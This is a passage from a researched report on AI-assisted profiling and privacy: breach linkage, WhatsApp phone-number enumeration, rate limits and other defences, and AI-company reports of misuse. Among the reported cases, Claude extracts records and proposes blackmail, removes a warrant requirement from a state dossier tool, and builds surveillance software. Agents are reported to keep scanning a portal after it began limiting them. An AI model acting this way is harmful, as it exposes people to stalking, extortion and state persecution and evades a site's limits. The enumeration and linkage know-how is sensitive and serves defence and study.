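Human investigators make mistakes too, as the false matches in the German court experiment showed. The 55% and 78% scores measure the share of questions each side answered correctly, which is closest to recall. A blank answer therefore scores the same as a confident but wrong name for somebody's sister, although the difference matters a great deal to the sister and to the woman wrongly named.

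### Planting false information

If an agent relies on what it finds online, people might be able to protect themselves by leaving false clues. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, who planted small lies that would be easy to reverse and wouldn't attract other people's attention. According to 爱范儿, these included thanking a fictional girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changing a birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altering the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

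The lies mostly failed. The agent compared the altered details with other sources and noted in the dossier that the volunteer was engaged in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect. The agent spent about 5% more of its budget trying to verify her, which is $5 on a $100 dossier. If the effects of such decoys simply added up, it would take 20 fictional girlfriends to double the cost, and listing that many in the acknowledgements would itself attract attention.

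This test covered one person and used deliberately weak decoys, so it can't show that false information never works. The altered birth year failed because the real one, or enough evidence to infer it, was still available elsewhere. A false birth year should last longer if nothing contradicts it, which may be the case for someone who has used it on every account since the age of fifteen. The decoys were also added late to an established record, and a person who has very little online might find it easier to mislead an agent.

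Ordinary records often disagree because people forget when an internship ended or mistype a year. An agent that looks for deliberate deception may mistake these errors for lies, and the false accusation of exaggerated achievements could have arisen this way. A reader who is told that the subject has been hiding something will also view the rest of the dossier differently. For a dissident, being labeled deceptive might do more harm than exposure of the information they were trying to protect.

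Decoys can mislead people as well as agents. A false home town does little damage, but a fictional partner in a published paper may confuse colleagues, and false details on a professional profile could look like fraud to an employer. Most people could reasonably use only mild, reversible lies, and the agent dealt with those easily.

### What people say they will do about it

In a separate user study, an AI system inferred personal attributes from participants' social media activity. It could profile them effectively from brief activity, and was significantly more accurate when it could use their interactions with others in their network as well as their basic profile details and the context of a single post. Participants were concerned about what the AI could infer, and most said they expected to think more carefully about what they did and revealed online.

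An intention stated right after an unsettling demonstration is weak evidence of lasting change. Even people who follow through can control only some of the information an agent uses. For the volunteer whose affair came to light, more careful posting would have helped only if the information came from the volunteer's own posts. It would not affect a relative's posts or an old university page, or remove data already in a breach corpus.

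The network result suggests that individual caution protects people even less. If interactions improve the inferences, a person who writes nothing revealing can still reveal something by whom they reply to. Suppose Marta Lind never mentions her own gardening again but keeps congratulating the same six members of the Ostrey allotment society on their marrows. Each reply is harmless, but the list of people she replies to indicates fairly well where she lives and what she does on Saturdays.

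### What the other cost figures count

Automated profiling for crime is older than these experiments. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested it on 101 volunteers. Their tool searched the web for each person and wrote a phishing e-mail based on the results. It gathered accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and produced an inaccurate profile for 4% of participants. The fully automated e-mails got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as e-mails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic ones. The groups were small, but phishing already didn't require deep investigation in 2024, and a correct job title and a plausible recent project may be enough.

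Trend Micro's *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* describes a tool that profiles a company's whole leadership team from their public LinkedIn activity. Trend Micro sells security products and benefits from alarming its customers, but it reports how long the tool took to build, which other accounts tend to leave out. Building it took a little over 24 hours with the help of an AI coding agent. Going from posts and photographs to targeted phishing messages then took under half an hour. For an attack on one company, building the tool would be nearly all the work. Spread over 100 companies, it would add less than 15 minutes to each, and building a second version would not require an expert programmer.

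*Automated profile inference* is a narrower task than writing a dossier. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced AutoProfiler, a system of four specialised agents that extracts personal attributes such as gender, occupation, health conditions and relationships from someone's online activity. One agent, the Strategist, coordinates repeated rounds of retrieving relevant material, inferring attributes from it and refining the results. The agents record their findings in a structured format, and the system manages its memory to handle long histories. AutoProfiler needs no worked examples or human intervention.

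AutoProfiler works more than 120 times as fast as human profilers and costs about one fiftieth as much. An hour of running the system therefore costs about 2.4 times as much as an hour of a person's time, but the system needs far fewer hours. Speed matters more than cost to some attackers. For example, a stalker with one target might be willing to pay a person's wages but need the answer before the target moves house.

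The saving is larger than in the comparison with investigators, probably because the work is easier to automate. AutoProfiler reads material about a user and draws inferences from it. An investigator, or an agent that replaces one, also has to find sources, pay for some of them, and run many searches that turn up nothing useful. A single ratio comparing AI with humans would hide this difference between the tasks.

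| Work | Cost with AI | Human comparison | Saving | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, set questions, 55% correct | $16 | $284 for the same score | 18-fold | Running the agent against about four hours of professional time |
| Paleka and colleagues, set questions, 78% correct | $70 | $284 for a score of 55% | 4-fold, with a better result | The same, with a higher budget for the agent |
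| Paleka and colleagues, full dossier | About $100 | About $2,200 | About 22-fold | Running the agent against volunteers' estimates of the hours needed |
| AutoProfiler | One fiftieth of the human cost | Human profilers | 50-fold | Inferring attributes from online activity |
| Chen and colleagues, one profile | Under $3 | None | None | Profiling someone from little more than a name and an affiliation |
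| *Cheap Date?* | Less than a tenth of the human cost | Workers in scam centres | More than 10-fold | Running a romance scam, with no profiling |

The last row comes from *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), which measured the cost of using agents to run romance scams in a synthetic online environment. Very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams independently, and the safety features of the leading models held up. Medium-sized open models could run the scams and didn't refuse, and they reduced the cost by more than 90%. This suggests that criminals don't need a leading model for romance scams. It is less clear that a medium-sized model would be good enough for profiling, since tracing someone's relatives through old records may require more skill than sending affectionate messages.

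The prices in the table differ by a factor of more than 30 because the products differ. Chen and colleagues' agent produces its profile within ten minutes, while a $100 dossier is as long as a long magazine feature. Paying more probably also has diminishing returns, as it did for the investigators' questions. Most of the danger for an ordinary person may therefore come from cheap profiles, since a few correct details are enough to make a scam convincing.

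When the scam figure is added to the earlier example of the fraudster, the choice of profile determines whether the fraud is profitable. With a $3 dossier, the total cost was $23 for a target worth $20, and $10 of that was the cost of approaching the target. If an agent cuts that $10 to $1, the total falls to $14 and the fraudster makes $6. If a $16 investigation then replaced the $3 dossier, the total would be $27 and the fraudster would lose $7. With a $100 dossier, the loss would be $91.

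A government could plausibly profile a whole town. At $100 each, dossiers on all 10,000 adults in a town would cost about $1 million. By the volunteers' estimate, the same work would take people 300,000 hours, or about 150 investigators working full time for a year. A police state could always find 150 investigators for a town it was worried about, but not for every town. At the agent's price, dossiers on all the adults in a country with 10 million of them would cost about $1 billion. If the error rate from the 20 dossiers held, nearly every one of those adults would have something false on file.

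## How much public interfaces give away, and which limits work

A government that wanted a dossier on every adult would first need a list of adults. Until October 2025, it could have copied much of that list from WhatsApp, whose servers confirmed which phone numbers had accounts, thousands of times a second. Researchers in Vienna checked numbers this way and found about 3.5 billion accounts.

### How enumeration works

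An outsider can enumerate a service's records if the identifiers are easy to guess, the service responds differently to real and made-up identifiers, and no effective limit prevents repeated requests. Ostrey's planning register met all three conditions. Its case numbers ran in sequence, a wrong number produced an error, and 640 requests were too few for anyone to notice.

Messaging apps meet the first two conditions by design. A new user uploads an address book, and the app shows which of the contacts already have accounts, a feature called contact discovery. The server has no way to tell a friend's number from a guess, so only a limit on queries stands in the way. With N possible identifiers, r queries a second in each session and s sessions at once, enumeration takes

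time = N / (r × s)

Two studies of WhatsApp tested phone numbers at very different rates. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2021) tested 50.5 million US numbers in 34 days, an average of 17.2 a second. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, reached about 7,000 a second in each session.

| Numbers to test | At 17.2 a second | At 7,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
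| 100 million (eight unknown digits) | 67 days | 4 hours |
| 2.87 billion (plausible US numbers) | 5.3 years | 4.7 days |
| 63.17 billion (plausible mobile numbers worldwide) | 116 years | 104 days |

With the five sessions that Gegenhuber and colleagues ran at once, the 104 days shrink to 21.

In 2012, an even earlier team tested 10 million numbers in under two and a half hours, or more than 1,100 a second. Both older studies used the official app, so WhatsApp had probably tightened that route by 2021. Gegenhuber and colleagues instead used unofficial software that contacted the servers directly, and they met no effective limit on that route. A service has to limit every route to the same data, because an attacker will use the fastest one.

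### The WhatsApp study

Gegenhuber and colleagues, who expected WhatsApp to block them quickly, began with the phone numbers that scrapers had taken from Facebook. When WhatsApp didn't block them, they generated plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries from public information about number formats. This gave 646 billion candidates, more than 90% of them in Austria and Indonesia. They cut the total to 63 billion by discarding ranges that those two countries don't appear to use.

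The researchers ran the queries from one university server between December 2024 and April 2025 and did not try to disguise them. Apart from one temporary ban, which they attribute to their own error, WhatsApp neither blocked nor contacted them. The main pass found 3.46 billion accounts, about one for every 18 phone numbers tried.

In some places, simply having a WhatsApp account is sensitive information. The team found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million in Myanmar, although both countries ban WhatsApp, and they cite reports that using it in China can put people at considerable risk. They also found five accounts in North Korea, few enough that the authorities there could investigate every holder if they had the numbers.

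### What came with each number

About 57% of the accounts had a public profile picture, and 29% had a public "about" text. Some of these texts mentioned religion, sexual orientation or drug use. Others contained government and military e-mail addresses or links to dating profiles.

To test whether someone could collect the pictures in bulk, the team downloaded 77 million of them in a few hours, all from accounts with the +1 country code. In a random sample of 500,000, software detected a face in about two thirds. At that rate, the full set would contain some 50 million pictures with faces, each attached to a phone number. Gegenhuber and colleagues warn that someone could use such a collection to look up a stranger's number from a photograph, though they didn't build a tool to do this.

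The servers also returned users' public encryption keys, regardless of their privacy settings. Senders need these keys to encrypt messages, and each device has a long-lived one called its identity key. From patterns in the numbering of other keys, the researchers could tell whether a phone ran Android or iOS and often estimate how long someone had used it.

An identity key can link records as well as a name can, even though it looks like random data. When the team moved a test account to a new phone number, its identity key stayed the same. Among identity keys that appeared on exactly two main devices, 96% had both phone numbers in the same country, which suggests that most of the owners had changed numbers. Suppose Marta Lind changes her number to escape a stalker who has saved her key. The stalker could enumerate the country's numbers and find her new one by matching the key. WhatsApp has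 since fixed a fault in its Android app that caused some of this reuse.

### The Facebook scrape

The Facebook numbers came from an earlier enumeration of the same kind. Clark (2021) explains in Facebook's statement, *The Facts on News Reports About Facebook Data*, that scrapers used the company's contact importer, a tool for finding friends. Their software imitated the app and uploaded large sets of phone numbers to see which matched users. It then collected information from the matching users' public profiles. Facebook changed the importer in 2019, but in April 2021 the press reported that data on more than 530 million users was freely available. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company €265 million (*Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset*, 2022).

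Almost every entry has a name, a gender and a phone number, and many also give an employer, birthday or home town. Gegenhuber and colleagues extracted 488 million valid numbers and found 281 million of them on WhatsApp. The paper's abstract and the University of Vienna's announcement both say "nearly half", but the counts work out to 58%.

The 58% measures how many numbers still reach someone, which is enough for a robocaller. It doesn't measure how many still reach the person named in the leak, because phone companies reassign numbers. In the US, about 4% of WhatsApp accounts disappeared each month during the study. If every account had been equally likely to disappear at that rate since 2019, only about 7% of the leaked US numbers would still have been active, but about 60% were. Most of the turnover is probably among short-lived accounts, while other people keep a number for years. But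 some of the 60% must be reassigned numbers, and anyone who matched those to the leaked names would identify the wrong people.

The two datasets are more dangerous together than either is alone. The Facebook data has names, the WhatsApp data has current photographs, and both include phone numbers, so a few lines of code could join them. In Italy, 39% of active WhatsApp numbers also appear in the Facebook data. An attacker who enumerated Italian accounts could therefore have put a probable name to about four in ten of them without further research.

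### How Meta responded

The researchers first told Meta, which owns WhatsApp, about the weak limits in September 2024, before they had tried large-scale enumeration. Meta marked their second report, in March 2025, as a duplicate. In April they reported that large-scale enumeration had worked, and Meta closed that report as "not applicable". The researchers reopened it, and in August they sent Meta a draft with a publication date. Eight days later WhatsApp asked for a meeting. By early October the researchers had retested the service and confirmed that the new defences worked.

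After nearly a year of reports, WhatsApp engaged with the problem and fixed it in about five weeks. WhatsApp says it had already been developing some of the defences and is improving how it handles academic reports.

In the university's announcement, WhatsApp's vice president of engineering, Nitin Gupta, described the data as basic, publicly available information and said the company had found no evidence that malicious actors had used the technique. This is only modestly reassuring, because one undisguised server had made billions of queries without prompting a response, and a more careful attacker might also have gone unnoticed. Searching old logs could provide better evidence, but only if WhatsApp had kept enough of them.

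WhatsApp now limits how many different accounts a user can look up and how many public pictures and "about" texts they can retrieve. It also no longer reveals when someone changed their picture. The picture limit exempts business accounts so that customers can recognise them. About 9% of accounts, or some 310 million, are business accounts. Anyone can open one without verification, and in some African countries about a third of users have one, so the exemption probably covers many ordinary people.

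### What agents add

Enumerating WhatsApp required human work but no AI. Volunteers had worked out how the official web client communicates with the servers, and the researchers had to handle unusual number formats in Austria, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico. That effort is well worth it on a service with billions of users. Suppose a programmer charges $400 to write a script for Ostrey's register, which has 640 cases. Each record then costs 63 cents. If an agent can do the same job for $4, each record costs less than a cent. Agents should therefore make the most difference on small services that nobody previously thought worth the effort.

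Besides writing the script, an agent can look for interfaces that a site uses but doesn't document, much as Paleka and colleagues' agent guessed subdomains. It can also use the data that enumeration returns. For example, about a billion WhatsApp accounts had a visible "about" text, and a language model could pick out the accounts whose text mentions an employer and search for their owners elsewhere.

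Researchers observed agents heavily probing public data sites in 2026. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported more than 200,000 requests to one US education site. Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, described scans that continued after the portal began to limit them. The AI Incident Database lists a third case, in which an agent reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics service, though officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

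Those agents appear to have been looking for statistics. Their behaviour suggests that agents may keep trying when a site resists, but it isn't evidence that agents are enumerating people.

### Limits on queries

A simple rate limit caps how many lookups an account can make in an hour or a day, but a cap high enough for normal use can still let a scraper collect data on many people. For example, a phone that checks the same 300 contacts every day makes 109,500 lookups in a year but covers only 300 people. A scraper making the same number of lookups could cover 109,500 people.

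WhatsApp uses a statistical method to estimate how many distinct accounts each user has ever looked up, which avoids keeping a full list of them. One common method converts each phone number into a random-looking string of bits and stores only the length of the longest run of zeros at the start of any string. About one string in 1,024 starts with ten zeros, so a run of ten suggests roughly a thousand different numbers. Looking up the same number again doesn't change the estimate, because it produces the same string. Real systems combine many such counters, because a single string with an unusually long run would otherwise distort the result.

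Under a hypothetical lifetime limit of 10,000 phone numbers per account, someone would need 287,000 accounts to test every plausible US number. That would stop most mass collection, but it wouldn't protect someone whose number a stalker already has, since one lookup is enough. The limit is also less effective against attackers who start with leaked data. If 58% of the numbers they test are active, instead of about 5%, each account yields roughly ten times as many results.

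An attacker can also open more accounts. TU Darmstadt's *How WhatsApp, Signal & Co Threaten Privacy*, an announcement of the study by Hagen and colleagues, warned that messaging services placed no noteworthy restrictions on signing up. A service can look for accounts that behave alike and limit them as a group. WhatsApp combines its counts with machine learning to identify likely scrapers early. These limits can also block legitimate users by mistake. For example, a shop that gains 20 customers a day would reach the invented limit in 500 days.

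Limits by network address are easier to set up but much cruder, because many households and offices share an address and an attacker can rent thousands. Snowflake, for example, helps people get around internet censorship by connecting them to volunteers' computers. A censor who asks for connections often enough can list those computers and block them. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) explains that Snowflake's developers still decided against limiting requests by address, because honest users often need several attempts to get a working connection.

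That paper suggests making each request take effort instead, for example by having the user's device solve a small computing puzzle first. Suppose WhatsApp required one second of computing per lookup. A new user with 300 contacts would wait five minutes. Testing 63 billion numbers would take 17.5 million hours of computing, which at one cent an hour would cost $175,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but a data broker or a government could easily afford it, since it comes to about a two-hundredth of a cent per account found. The paper also proposes anonymous credentials, which could let people prove they are entitled to another request without revealing who they are.

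### Identifiers that are hard to guess

Making an identifier longer helps only if the service assigns it at random. Austria's phone numbers vary in length, and the country has 511 billion possible mobile numbers for about nine million people. Gegenhuber and colleagues narrowed these to 480 million by identifying the blocks in common use. A single session can test that many in 19 hours.

Random identifiers are far more effective. If Ostrey gave each of its 640 cases a random code of 12 letters and digits, there would be about 4.7 billion billion possible codes. Someone making 35,000 guesses a second would take about 6,700 years on average to find the first real case. A neighbour could still look up a case using the code on a notice outside the building, but a journalist who suspected the council of favouring one builder could no longer go through all the cases unless the council published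 a separate list.

WhatsApp is moving partly in this direction. SC Media's *WhatsApp introduces usernames to enhance user privacy* (2026) reports that users will be able to share a username instead of a phone number. WhatsApp will have no public directory of usernames, and users will be able to require strangers to enter a key before messaging them. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing new phone number privacy for usernames* (2026) reports that usernames hide the number by default from people who haven't saved it, and that in November WhatsApp was testing settings that let users choose who sees it.

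This should help someone who joins a group chat with strangers. It does less against enumeration as long as people can still look up accounts by phone number, because an attacker can guess the numbers without being shown them. Usernames may also be easier to guess than random codes. WhatsApp will let creators and businesses claim the names they use on Instagram or Facebook, which is convenient for their followers but also links the accounts. Marta would likewise link her accounts if she registered as quietheron.

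### Giving the same answer every time

A password-reset page can reply "If this address has an account, we have sent it a link" whether or not the account exists. This stops a stranger from testing addresses there, as long as the page takes equally long to respond either way. A small drawback is that someone who mistypes their address will wait for an e-mail that never comes.

The sign-up page must also hide whether an account exists, or an attacker will use that page instead. This defence would defeat the purpose of contact discovery, which is to show users which of their friends have accounts. A messaging service could return fake encryption keys for numbers without accounts, but people would then send messages that nobody received.

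A service can limit what it reveals when it confirms that a phone number is registered. Signal, a messaging app, encrypts names and pictures with a key that the user's app shares only with people the user has contacted. Someone testing numbers in bulk could still learn which ones are registered, but couldn't see the names or pictures. The drawback is that users can't rely on a name or picture to check that they have typed a friend's number correctly.

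### Private contact discovery

Some proposed defences protect the address book from the service. An early approach was to upload hashes, scrambled values computed from the phone numbers. But there are so few phone numbers that someone can calculate all the hashes in advance. According to the TU Darmstadt announcement, an attacker can recover a number from its hash within milliseconds.

*Private set intersection* is stronger. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, the user's phone picks a secret number a and the server picks a secret number b. A function H turns each phone number x into a value that each side can raise to the power of its secret number. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly recover the secret number from the result.

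1. The phone sends H(x)ᵃ for each contact x.
2. The server raises this to the power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ.
3. The phone removes its own secret, leaving H(x)ᵇ.
4. The phone looks for this value in the server's list of H(y)ᵇ for every registered number y.

The server doesn't learn who the contacts are, and the phone can't decode other entries in the list without querying the server. But at 32 bytes per entry, a list of 3.5 billion accounts would be 112 gigabytes. Practical designs shrink or divide the list, though Gegenhuber and colleagues still consider them difficult to deploy at the scale messaging services need.

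Private set intersection also doesn't stop enumeration, because an attacker can submit every possible number as a contact. It may even make limits harder to enforce. If the phone uses a new secret each time, the server can't distinguish the same 300 contacts from 300 new ones, so it has to limit the total number submitted rather than the number of distinct contacts, which is a cruder rule. Signal described a different design in 2017, based on trusted hardware, but Hagen and colleagues could still query Signal about every US mobile number for their 2021 study.

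### Logins, bot detection and bulk export

Requiring a login lets a service count requests per account and ban accounts, but it doesn't stop enumeration. WhatsApp already required one, and the Vienna team used five accounts. A login has greater drawbacks on a public register, because search engines and archives can no longer read the pages, and people who want to look up a landlord or an employer may have to identify themselves first.

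Bot detection would probably have caught the Vienna server if WhatsApp had applied it to that route, because no ordinary user looks up most of the plausible phone numbers in the world. An agent that uses a normal browser and requests a few hundred pages a day is harder to recognise. Blocking all automated visitors would also hurt people who use agents for good reasons. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* points out that agents help the public apply for benefits and understand complex policies, although the extra demand can strain unprepared services. A site could limit each person to their own records, with or without an agent, but that only works for records that belong to somebody.

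Limits on bulk export stop anyone from taking a whole database at once, but they do little to stop a slow collector or a group of collectors who each take a part, and they hurt researchers most. Gegenhuber (2026) argues in *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* that researchers need to be able to test communication systems without the operator's cooperation, because some failures would otherwise remain invisible. The WhatsApp study supports this argument, since it found about 2.9 million devices with reused encryption keys, which nobody could have counted from a small sample. Meta had also shown little interest in the team's reports for most of a year.

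A platform could give approved researchers a higher limit, but it would then choose who examines it. An independent body could approve them instead. A simpler compromise for public registers is to publish a complete file without the fields that make linkage easy. Ostrey could release every planning decision with the type of project, the outcome and the builder's name, but no street address. The journalist could then check for favouritism, while quietheron's greenhouse would be one of two in the file, with nothing to show where it stands.

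### Copies already made

These limits apply only to future queries. Facebook closed its loophole in 2019, two years before the data became freely available, and Clark conceded that the company can't always prevent such collections from recirculating. Gegenhuber and colleagues deleted their WhatsApp data before publishing, but anyone else who made a similar copy before October 2025 could still have the photographs and numbers, even if the users have since made their profiles private.

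A user such as Marta can make an old copy of her data less useful by changing her phone number, but she must then give the new one to every friend, bank and doctor. The first friend to upload an address book with her name and new number links the two again.

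## Reports of misuse, surveillance and the use of breached records

Most people keep the same phone number for years, so a record that leaked long ago can still be used to find them. Criminals were searching such records before language models existed. AI companies and journalists have since documented people using AI to collect, sort or search information about others. How much the AI mattered in each case depends on what the same person could have done without it.

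### Why old breaches stay useful

A stolen password loses most of its value when its owner changes it, but the details stored with it stay accurate much longer. A birth date never changes. People keep an e-mail address because changing it means updating every account that uses it, and many choose the same username wherever they sign up. These details can be used to link records long after everything else in a record is out of date.

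Suppose 5% of people give up their e-mail address each year and 10% change their phone number. After ten years, 60% of the people in a breach corpus would still have the same address and 35% the same number. If the two changes were independent, 74% of the records would still contain a current e-mail address or phone number. The true share would be somewhat lower, because people who move abroad or hide from someone often change both at once.

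An e-mail address that is no longer in use can still link old records. Suppose that in 2014 Marta Lind ordered seeds online with an e-mail address she has since closed, and the shop's customer database later leaked, including her name and street address. The gardening forum's database leaked too, with each member's username and sign-up e-mail address. The closed address appears in both leaks, so anyone who has them can learn quietheron's name and where she lived in 2014 without using the race results, the greenhouse or a language model.

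Errors build up when someone links records in a chain. If each link is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of five links is right about 86% of the time. Families share phone numbers, phone companies reassign them, and a stranger may have registered as quietheron on another site. A service that merges records automatically could show Marta as owing the debts of her phone number's previous owner.

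### What different leaks contain

A *password dump* is a list of e-mail addresses or usernames with their passwords, often scrambled. It contains little about anyone's life, but it shows who had an account, which is revealing if the service was a dating site. Even an expired password can help link accounts. Two addresses with the same unusual password probably belong to one person, though a shared common password is almost no evidence of this.

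A *customer database* contains what a company needed to do business, such as names, delivery addresses, phone numbers and purchases. This is usually the most useful kind of leak for finding someone, because a single row may have both a name and an address.

An *infostealer log* is the data that malicious software has copied from one infected computer. It can include saved passwords, browsing history and the cookies that keep the user logged in. Because the log covers every account the person used on that computer, a pseudonymous account may appear next to one in the owner's real name, so nobody has to work out the link. Until the cookies expire, a thief may be able to use them to open the accounts. SOCRadar, a security firm, warns that a hijacked session with the chatbot Claude could expose past conversations and uploaded files. The thief would see those conversations unmasked, and Ko and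 colleagues' agent identified someone even from masked ones.

### Lookup services before language models

In Russia, the trade in personal records is called *probiv*. Customers of Telegram bots such as Eye of God could enter a phone number, a name or a number plate and, for a small fee, receive that person's records from a merged collection of leaks and registers. Other sellers bribed employees of phone companies, banks or the police to look up current records, which no outside agent could reach. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat used purchased phone and travel records to identify the security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Bellingcat said such data cost a few hundred euros.

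The Chinese practice of *kaihe*, or "box opening", means publishing someone's private details, often to punish them in an online quarrel. The details can come from "social engineering databases", which are searchable collections of leaked records. In March 2025 it emerged that the teenage daughter of an executive at the Chinese internet company Baidu had published the details of people she was arguing with. Baidu denied that the data came from its own systems and blamed one of these databases, hosted abroad. If that is right, she could have found the details by searching the database, without using AI.

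People-finder websites openly offer a similar service in other countries, and they can also leak data. According to *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces*, security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found about 450 gigabytes of images in unprotected storage belonging to one of them, ClarityCheck. Some of the images were of children. A second error exposed e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

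An agent therefore adds little for someone who already has a phone number and access to a good lookup service. It should help more when the searcher has no identifier to look up, as with quietheron's posts, or when the data is free text that somebody would otherwise have to read. It could also build a lookup service for someone who lacks the skill to build one.

### Criminals and stolen records

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum connected Claude, Anthropic's model, to a set of infostealer logs. Claude helped sort the websites each victim had visited into categories, such as social media and games, and rank them by number of visits. It then built profiles of the victims' interests and behaviour, which the person showed off on the forum.

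A script can count visits, so Claude probably helped mainly by making sense of long lists of unfamiliar sites. Anthropic says the method allows more sophisticated targeting, but it doesn't describe anyone the forum member went on to attack. The profiles also involved little linkage, since each victim's data came from their own computer.

In another case from the same report, a criminal used Claude's coding agent in a campaign of data theft and extortion that may have affected 17 organisations in a month. The agent extracted thousands of personal records from the stolen files, including medical and financial details, and proposed ways to profit from them, such as blackmailing individuals as well as the organisation. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed, the targets were an organisation's largest donors. Finding people to blackmail previously required someone to read the files, and Carlini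 and colleagues expected models to make this kind of work cheaper. Anthropic reports ransom demands to organisations of $75,000 to $500,000 or more, but no case in which the criminal blackmailed a donor or a patient.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest example of someone using AI to combine breached records. In spring 2026, a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker broke into the systems of European political parties, media outlets and other organisations. The hacker stole about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacker built a search engine called "fafsearch", which cross-referenced the newly stolen data with records from other breaches. It converted phone numbers and national identity numbers to a standard format so that they would match, and ranked the results.

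The hacker loaded fafsearch with tens of millions of rows, including health identifiers and justice-system records, and put it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people associated with a political movement. Someone named in both an old medical leak and a new list of party donors could appear in a single search result, which is far more useful to a harasser than either record alone.

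Claude's contribution was software engineering. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a language model had to judge each match, and a search engine of this kind can run without one. The result resembles a Russian lookup bot, except that one person built it while also running a hacking campaign. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the same person would have needed without AI. The older bots show that programmers could already build such a service, so AI changes how many people can do it. Banning the hacker from Claude wouldn't take an existing search engine offline.

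Another French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of links to the data-theft group ShinyHunters, combined several French breaches in a searchable service. One breach held about 400,000 records from a telecoms or internet company, including bank account numbers. The platform also had a shop that sold stolen payment cards along with a map of the victims' addresses. Anthropic says the criminal used a stolen key for its models to continue developing the shop, but it doesn't say how much of the search service Claude wrote. The case is good evidence that criminals still find it worthwhile to merge breaches, but a weak basis for judging what AI contributes.

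### State surveillance

Some cases AI companies describe as surveillance are only plans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a warning system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and raise an alert when people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related" were travelling. ChatGPT helped write the proposal, but the user didn't ask it to build the system, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built it.

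Two other users apparently linked to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT to find out who was funding an X account critical of the government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. It returned only public information, which didn't include the answers. These failures are weak evidence that current agents would also fail, since they can search for much longer and test their own guesses.

By early 2026 similar users were profiling people to approach them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who looked up public information about Americans and drafted e-mails offering officials and policy analysts paid consulting work. In one case the user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile, and the model tailored the message to that person's career. The users chose the targets and would have had to send the e-mails themselves.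 OpenAI found no sign that anyone replied.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operator linked to Iran who used Claude to build and run an automated profiling tool, gave it an existing list of targets, and had it collect open-source information on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. This is the reported case most similar to the dossier experiment by Paleka and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the profiles were, where the original list came from, or what happened to the people on it.

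Another operator, whose aims matched those of Chinese state security, was looking for people in Syria who could inform on Uyghur fighters. The operator used tools other than Claude to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records, matched identities across platforms and profiled people who might be open to an approach because of debt, family separation or disillusionment. The operator was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live, because Chinese security services could put pressure on those relatives.

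A complaint about money in one group and a mention of a mother in Xinjiang in another are ordinary remarks on their own, but a recruiter who combines them can tell whom to approach and how. Claude also drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies, so the operator could hold these conversations without speaking the language. The human operator still collected the messages and offered people money for information. Claude refused some requests, including one about covert interrogation.

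Two units that Anthropic links to Iran's security services used Claude mostly for programming and analysis. One ran an analysis of 155,216 tweets that named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built tools to match phone numbers to identities and to unmask users of a messaging service. It also built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility but secretly collected people's social media identities. Both units fed a central system in which a person's file could include a national identity number, religious or political beliefs, a criminal record and social media accounts. Claude refused when the units openly asked for profiling, but helped with much of the surveillance software.

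A state can also compel companies to hand over data that outsiders can't obtain. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. A language model on the service's own computers writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the dossier component. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban had no effect on the finished platform, and no AI company can see the dossiers it produces.

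The evidence on whether AI replaces surveillance staff is mixed. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence that surveillance has become cheaper. However, Anthropic's fuller account of the case describes one operator compiling dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and Falun Gong figures, and gives no staffing or output figures from before AI was used. OpenAI, by contrast, describes a Chinese police campaign against critics that used AI models and still employed at least hundreds of people.

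### A police prototype and a chatbot

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces, based on images it collected from the public internet. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* relays a September 2026 WIRED report about a prototype called InquiryIQ that extends these searches. An investigator uploads a photograph and gets a possible match. An AI assistant then searches the web for that person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates.

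Clearview says that it is still testing the tool, that police don't have it yet, and that a person would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found each fact, which could help a defence lawyer as much as a prosecutor.

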